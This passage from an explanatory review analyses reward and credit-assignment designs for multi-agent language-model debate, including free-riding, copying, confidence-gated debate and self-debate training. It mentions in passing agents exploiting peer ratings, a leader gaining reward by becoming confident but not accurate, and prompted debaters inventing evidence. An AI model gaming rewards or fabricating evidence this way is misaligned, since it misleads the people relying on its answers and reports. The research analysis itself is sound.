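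The two rewards lead to the same outcome for a general reason. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* proves that subtracting a quantity from the shared reward doesn't change an agent's average update, provided the quantity doesn't depend on what that agent wrote. Marginal credit subtracts the group's score without the agent, which meets this condition. It therefore can't correct a bad incentive in a fully shared reward, but it can remove some of the noise from the other agents' luck.

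In the paper's main experiment, teams of nine small agents answered school mathematics problems, and a program picked one answer at random. Copies trained on an estimate of their own contribution improved more than copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. They also tolerated larger updates. At one setting, four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward collapsed, while none of the ten trained on the contribution estimate did. A related estimate brought no improvement in teams of three. The agents never read one another's answers, so the experiment shows faster learning but doesn't show that free-riding decreased.

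Rewarding whichever debater's answer the group adopts rewards being chosen, not contributing. In an example from the same paper, a program picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer otherwise. If both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing but would still receive an average reward of 0.8.

Splitting the credit between successful searchers creates a different problem because it can reward duplicate searches. The Shapley value, a standard way to share out a group's gains, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. If A and B find the same flaw, each gets 0.5. If a search takes effort worth 0.3, each would gain by searching even when certain that the other will search too.

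Calculating a debater's marginal credit requires knowing how the group would have done without it. Deleting its messages from the transcript isn't enough, because the others may have built on them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using only two agents, a "Thinker" that writes reasoning and a "Solver" that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus what the Solver scores when it answers alone, so reasoning that the Solver didn't need earns nothing. The same subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because only the Solver can give a final answer. Its reward instead combines the pair's score with its solo score.

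Compared with a shared reward, this credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. Other results varied widely. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. Li and colleagues ran each version once and gave the credit method extra computation for the solo answers, so these results are weak evidence of an advantage.

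*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) defines the missing agent's replacement more generally, as a fixed stand-in that may do nothing or be an older model. The choice of stand-in matters because a debater that adds more than a silent one may still add less than an ordinary model would.

Other methods replace the rerun with a model's judgment. In a second method by Li and colleagues, the two agents rate themselves and each other, and the ratings move each agent's reward by less than 0.2 from a base score of +1 or −1. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the whole transcript and describe each agent's contribution. Either method could reward an agent for merely appearing useful, and Li and colleagues warn that agents may exploit the ratings.

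### A bonus for one's own answer

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward called MAC-SPGG specifically to stop free-riding. Several models answer in turn. Each reads either the previous answer or all earlier ones, and the last model's answer is final. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the search game, model i receives

Rᵢ = (ρ/n)S − kᵢ − P·[S < M] + γS·sᵢ/M.

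Here S is the score of the final answer, sᵢ is the score of the model's own answer, and kᵢ is the amount of resources used to produce that answer. The n models share the group's return, ρS, equally. If the final score falls below a pass mark M, each model loses P.

The last term, which is new, ties part of the reward to the model's own answer, whether or not that answer changes the result. If S = 0.9, M = 0.6 and γ = 1, a model that raises its own score from 0.4 to 0.8 earns an extra 0.6, even if the final answer would have scored 0.9 anyway. Marginal credit would give it nothing in that case.

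Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where no model would gain by changing its strategy at any stage. In this equilibrium, every model contributes and the group passes. The bonus makes it worthwhile for a model to write a better answer, and the penalty makes it too risky to let the group fail.

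The result depends heavily on its assumptions, however. One is that ρ/n exceeds the highest marginal cost, meaning the most that producing one more point of quality can subtract from a model's payoff. In an ordinary public goods game, where contributions add up, a contributor would then gain more than it gave up even without the bonus, so there would be no dilemma to solve. Liang and colleagues also assume that every model's score is above zero, because language models always write something. This makes "everyone contributes" true by assumption, so the real result is that the group passes.

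A third assumption is that the effort needed to produce an answer depends only on its quality, so a good answer always takes more effort than a bad one. This leaves out the free-rider that matters most in debate, a model that repeats a good answer it has just read. Repeating the answer takes little effort, but the model would receive the bonus as if it had done the work.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, with the mechanism off and on. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The mixed group consists of Llama, Qwen and the much smaller SmolLM2.

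| Group and what each model reads | MMLU, off | MMLU, on | GSM8K, off | GSM8K, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, previous answer | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
| Three Qwens, previous answer | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| Mixed, all earlier answers | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| Three Qwens, all earlier answers | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

These gains are large, but a single Qwen scored 89% on GSM8K, and 92% when shown worked examples. Three Qwens without the mechanism did worse than one, so most of the improvement on that test recovered accuracy the chain had lost. The comparison also switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. Training changed only small controllers that adjust how each language model generates its answer.

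Accuracy also depended on the order of the models. On GSM8K, it was 61–72% with SmolLM2 last and 90–96% in every other order. A reward that gets the first two models to search helps little if the third can't recognise what they found.

### Searching only when an answer looks doubtful

If the reward ignores length, a debater loses no reward by searching longer, but someone still has to pay for the computation. Developers would have less reason to penalise long searches if debates took place only when they were likely to help.

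Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, propose a procedure of this kind, called LASE:

1. One model, the leader, answers alone.
2. A program looks at how probable the leader found each word of its final answer. If these probabilities show little doubt, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a second model challenges the answer and the leader revises it.
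4. If the leader is still unsure, it consults a supportive model and then, if necessary, an expert.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE answered 87.2% of MATH500 correctly and used about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven answers got 86.4% right with 5,200 tokens, and a debate between three agents got 74.8% right with 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all the methods scored within about a percentage point of each other, so the saving in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

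Yoa and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much accuracy improves over the leader alone. It equals the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, times the chance that a model it consults has a right answer, times the increase in accuracy from seeing that answer. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, a consulted model has a right answer for half of those, and seeing it raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, then overall accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting models without a right answer does not lower accuracy on average.

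This formula leaves out the leader's confident mistakes, because nobody looks for them. Even when the leader gave every word of its final answer a probability of at least 99%, it was wrong 14.5% of the time. A leader that is sure about walking to the car wash would never open a debate, so the group would miss the flaw. This isn't free-riding, because the leader isn't waiting for anyone.

Training could make the problem worse. If opening a debate lowered the leader's reward, the leader could get more reward by becoming confident than by becoming accurate. Yoa and colleagues avoid this because they use existing models without further training.

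### Scoring changes of mind

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a debater loses nothing by revising. If there are two possible answers, it should switch as soon as it thinks its own is less than 50% likely to be right. Stubbornness has no advantage under this reward, but copying does, because a right answer earns the same whether the debater worked it out or took it from a partner.

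Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models with this kind of reward. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question eight times. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, training skips the question.
2. A program selects two of the responses. In the more successful version, it takes one response for each of the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both responses and answers the question again, four or eight times.
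4. Every answer from either stage earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The table compares this training method with and without the debate stage. Five copies of each model debated for one round, and the figures are average percentages over four mathematics tests. The gain from debating is the score after the debate minus the score from a vote on the copies' first answers.

| Model | Accuracy after debate, ordinary training | Accuracy after debate, self-debate training | Gain from debating, ordinary training | Gain from debating, self-debate training |
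|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.6 | 35.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 57.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 61.6 | −0.6 | 4.9 |

Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, since the debate stage adds four or eight scored answers to the first eight. But the larger gain from debating suggests the models also learned to use what they read.

Self-debate training gives a model little opportunity to free-ride. Each first answer earns its own score, so the model can't do well by answering carelessly and relying on the second stage. The model also sees only one response for each of the two answers, so it can't simply follow the majority. However, in step 1, training skips the car-wash question if all eight attempts answer "walk", so the model gets no practice at challenging a shared mistake.

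Pulici and colleagues come closer to rewarding critics for corrections, because their formula subtracts twice the share of generators that were right. But leaving length aside, a right answer still earns a critic 2 points more than a wrong one, however many generators were right. The generators answer before the critic starts, so the subtraction can't change the average direction of training in a plain policy-gradient update.

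The results fit this reading. In the same debate format, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% with the original model to 41.9% after training. Critics trained without the subtraction reached 41.1%, and the 0.8-point gap could be due to chance. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 16.9% to 19.3% for other models in the same role.

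Debating made a bigger difference than how the critics were rewarded, since the trained generators averaged only 36.7% without critics. But the debates used about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues didn't test whether a simple vote with the same computation would have done as well.

A designer could go further and pay a bonus b to a debater that corrects its answer and gives a sound reason. Suppose the debater thinks its current answer is right with probability p, the only alternative is right otherwise, and a right final answer earns 1 point. If it can give a reason that would pass, it should switch when

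(1 − p)(1 + b) > p.

With b = 0.5, the debater would abandon answers that it considers up to 60% likely to be right, so the bonus overcorrects for stubbornness. Deducting the same amount for giving up a right answer brings the threshold back to 50%. The bonus would also give the debater a reason to start with a wrong answer and correct it later, unless a right first answer earned at least as much.

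Requiring a reason denies the bonus to a debater that only writes "I agree", but a debater can still earn it by repeating its partner's argument along with the answer. Giving the bonus only for reasons that are new to the debate would direct it to the debater that found them. The others would still have an incentive to accept a sound objection, because they are also scored on whether their final answer is right. None of the training experiments above tests such a bonus.

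### Taking away the chance to wait

Collecting the first answers before any debater reads the others' prevents copying in the first round. The usual deliberative protocol already does this, but if only the final answer counts, a debater can write anything in the first round and copy in the second. The first answers must therefore affect the reward to remove the reason to wait for another debater's answer.

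Suppose a share s of each debater's reward in the search game depends on its sealed answer. Searching before the answers are sealed is then worth at least sB to a debater, whatever the others do. With B = 3.2 and c = 0.8, every debater will search if s is above 25%. Somebody always finds the mistake, but because the searches are duplicated, each debater ends up with 2.40 points, no more than when they free-ride.

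Duplicated searches are less wasteful if they can turn up different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a majority vote goes wrong, in which N debaters count as only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five debaters with a correlation of 0.25 count as 2.5. If reading the same messages raised the correlation to 0.7, they would count as 1.3. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this growing similarity is one reason why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then falls. Sealing preserves the differences between debaters in the first round, but it can't create any. Five copies of a model that always says "walk" will seal the same mistake five times.

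Assigning one debater to search avoids the duplication, and a line in its prompt is enough to distinguish it from the other copies. The assigned debater has no reason to refuse as long as B is greater than c. But the assignment doesn't change the payoffs, so if B is less than c, a searcher trained on its own reward would learn to make only a token effort. Rotating the job divides the work, but each debater would still gain by shirking on its turn unless the others could respond as the players in the slot-machine games do.

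Relying on one searcher also makes the group more likely to miss a flaw. If a search finds a flaw 60% of the time, one searcher misses it 40% of the time, while five independent searchers would all miss it about 1% of the time.

The searcher may also object to right answers. Suppose 20% of the group's answers are wrong, and the searcher objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then raises valid objections in 14% of debates and mistaken ones in 16%, so more than half of its objections are mistaken. The models in *The Cost of Consensus* often gave up right answers, and a group of such models could lose much of what the searcher gains. Rewarding the searcher for every objection would make this worse. The challenger in LASE has a similar job, but Yoa and colleagues report only how the whole procedure performs, so the challenger's own effect is unknown.

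Designers can also use debaters that start with different views, so that a disagreement prompts the search. Telling one copy to defend "drive" guarantees a disagreement, but the copy will argue for its side whether or not it has a good reason. When Chen and colleagues prompted competitive debaters in this way, the debaters often invented evidence.

Different models may disagree without being told to. The formula by Gorbett and colleagues shows how much this could help. The table applies it to two models that each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

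| Correlation between their errors | How often they disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 16% |

Less correlated models disagree more often, and their agreement is more reliable. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between different models to decide whether to hold a debate. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B first answer independently, and if they agree, the process stops. If not, they debate until they agree, reach a fixed limit, or get stuck by swapping answers or repeating themselves. Further agents then vote, some after reading about the debate and others after working on the question from scratch.

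HCP-MAD correctly answered 54.0% of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test, compared with 51.0% for the best rival method. The agents that start from scratch are a useful safeguard because they can't copy from the debate, but they join only after a disagreement. Liu, Yao and colleagues describe the two models' initial agreement as reliable because it is right more than 75% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the agreed answers could still be wrong, and no agent would check them.

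Mixing models doesn't always help. Pulici and colleagues found that three separately trained generators and critics did only 0.6 percentage points better than copies of one generator and one critic, which could be chance. In Liang and colleagues' tests, three Qwens did about as well as the mixed group or better. A different model adds new answers, but if it is weaker, more of them are wrong, and the other models may adopt them. That may be why debate did so much harm in Wynn and colleagues' group of one Llama and two weaker Mistrals.
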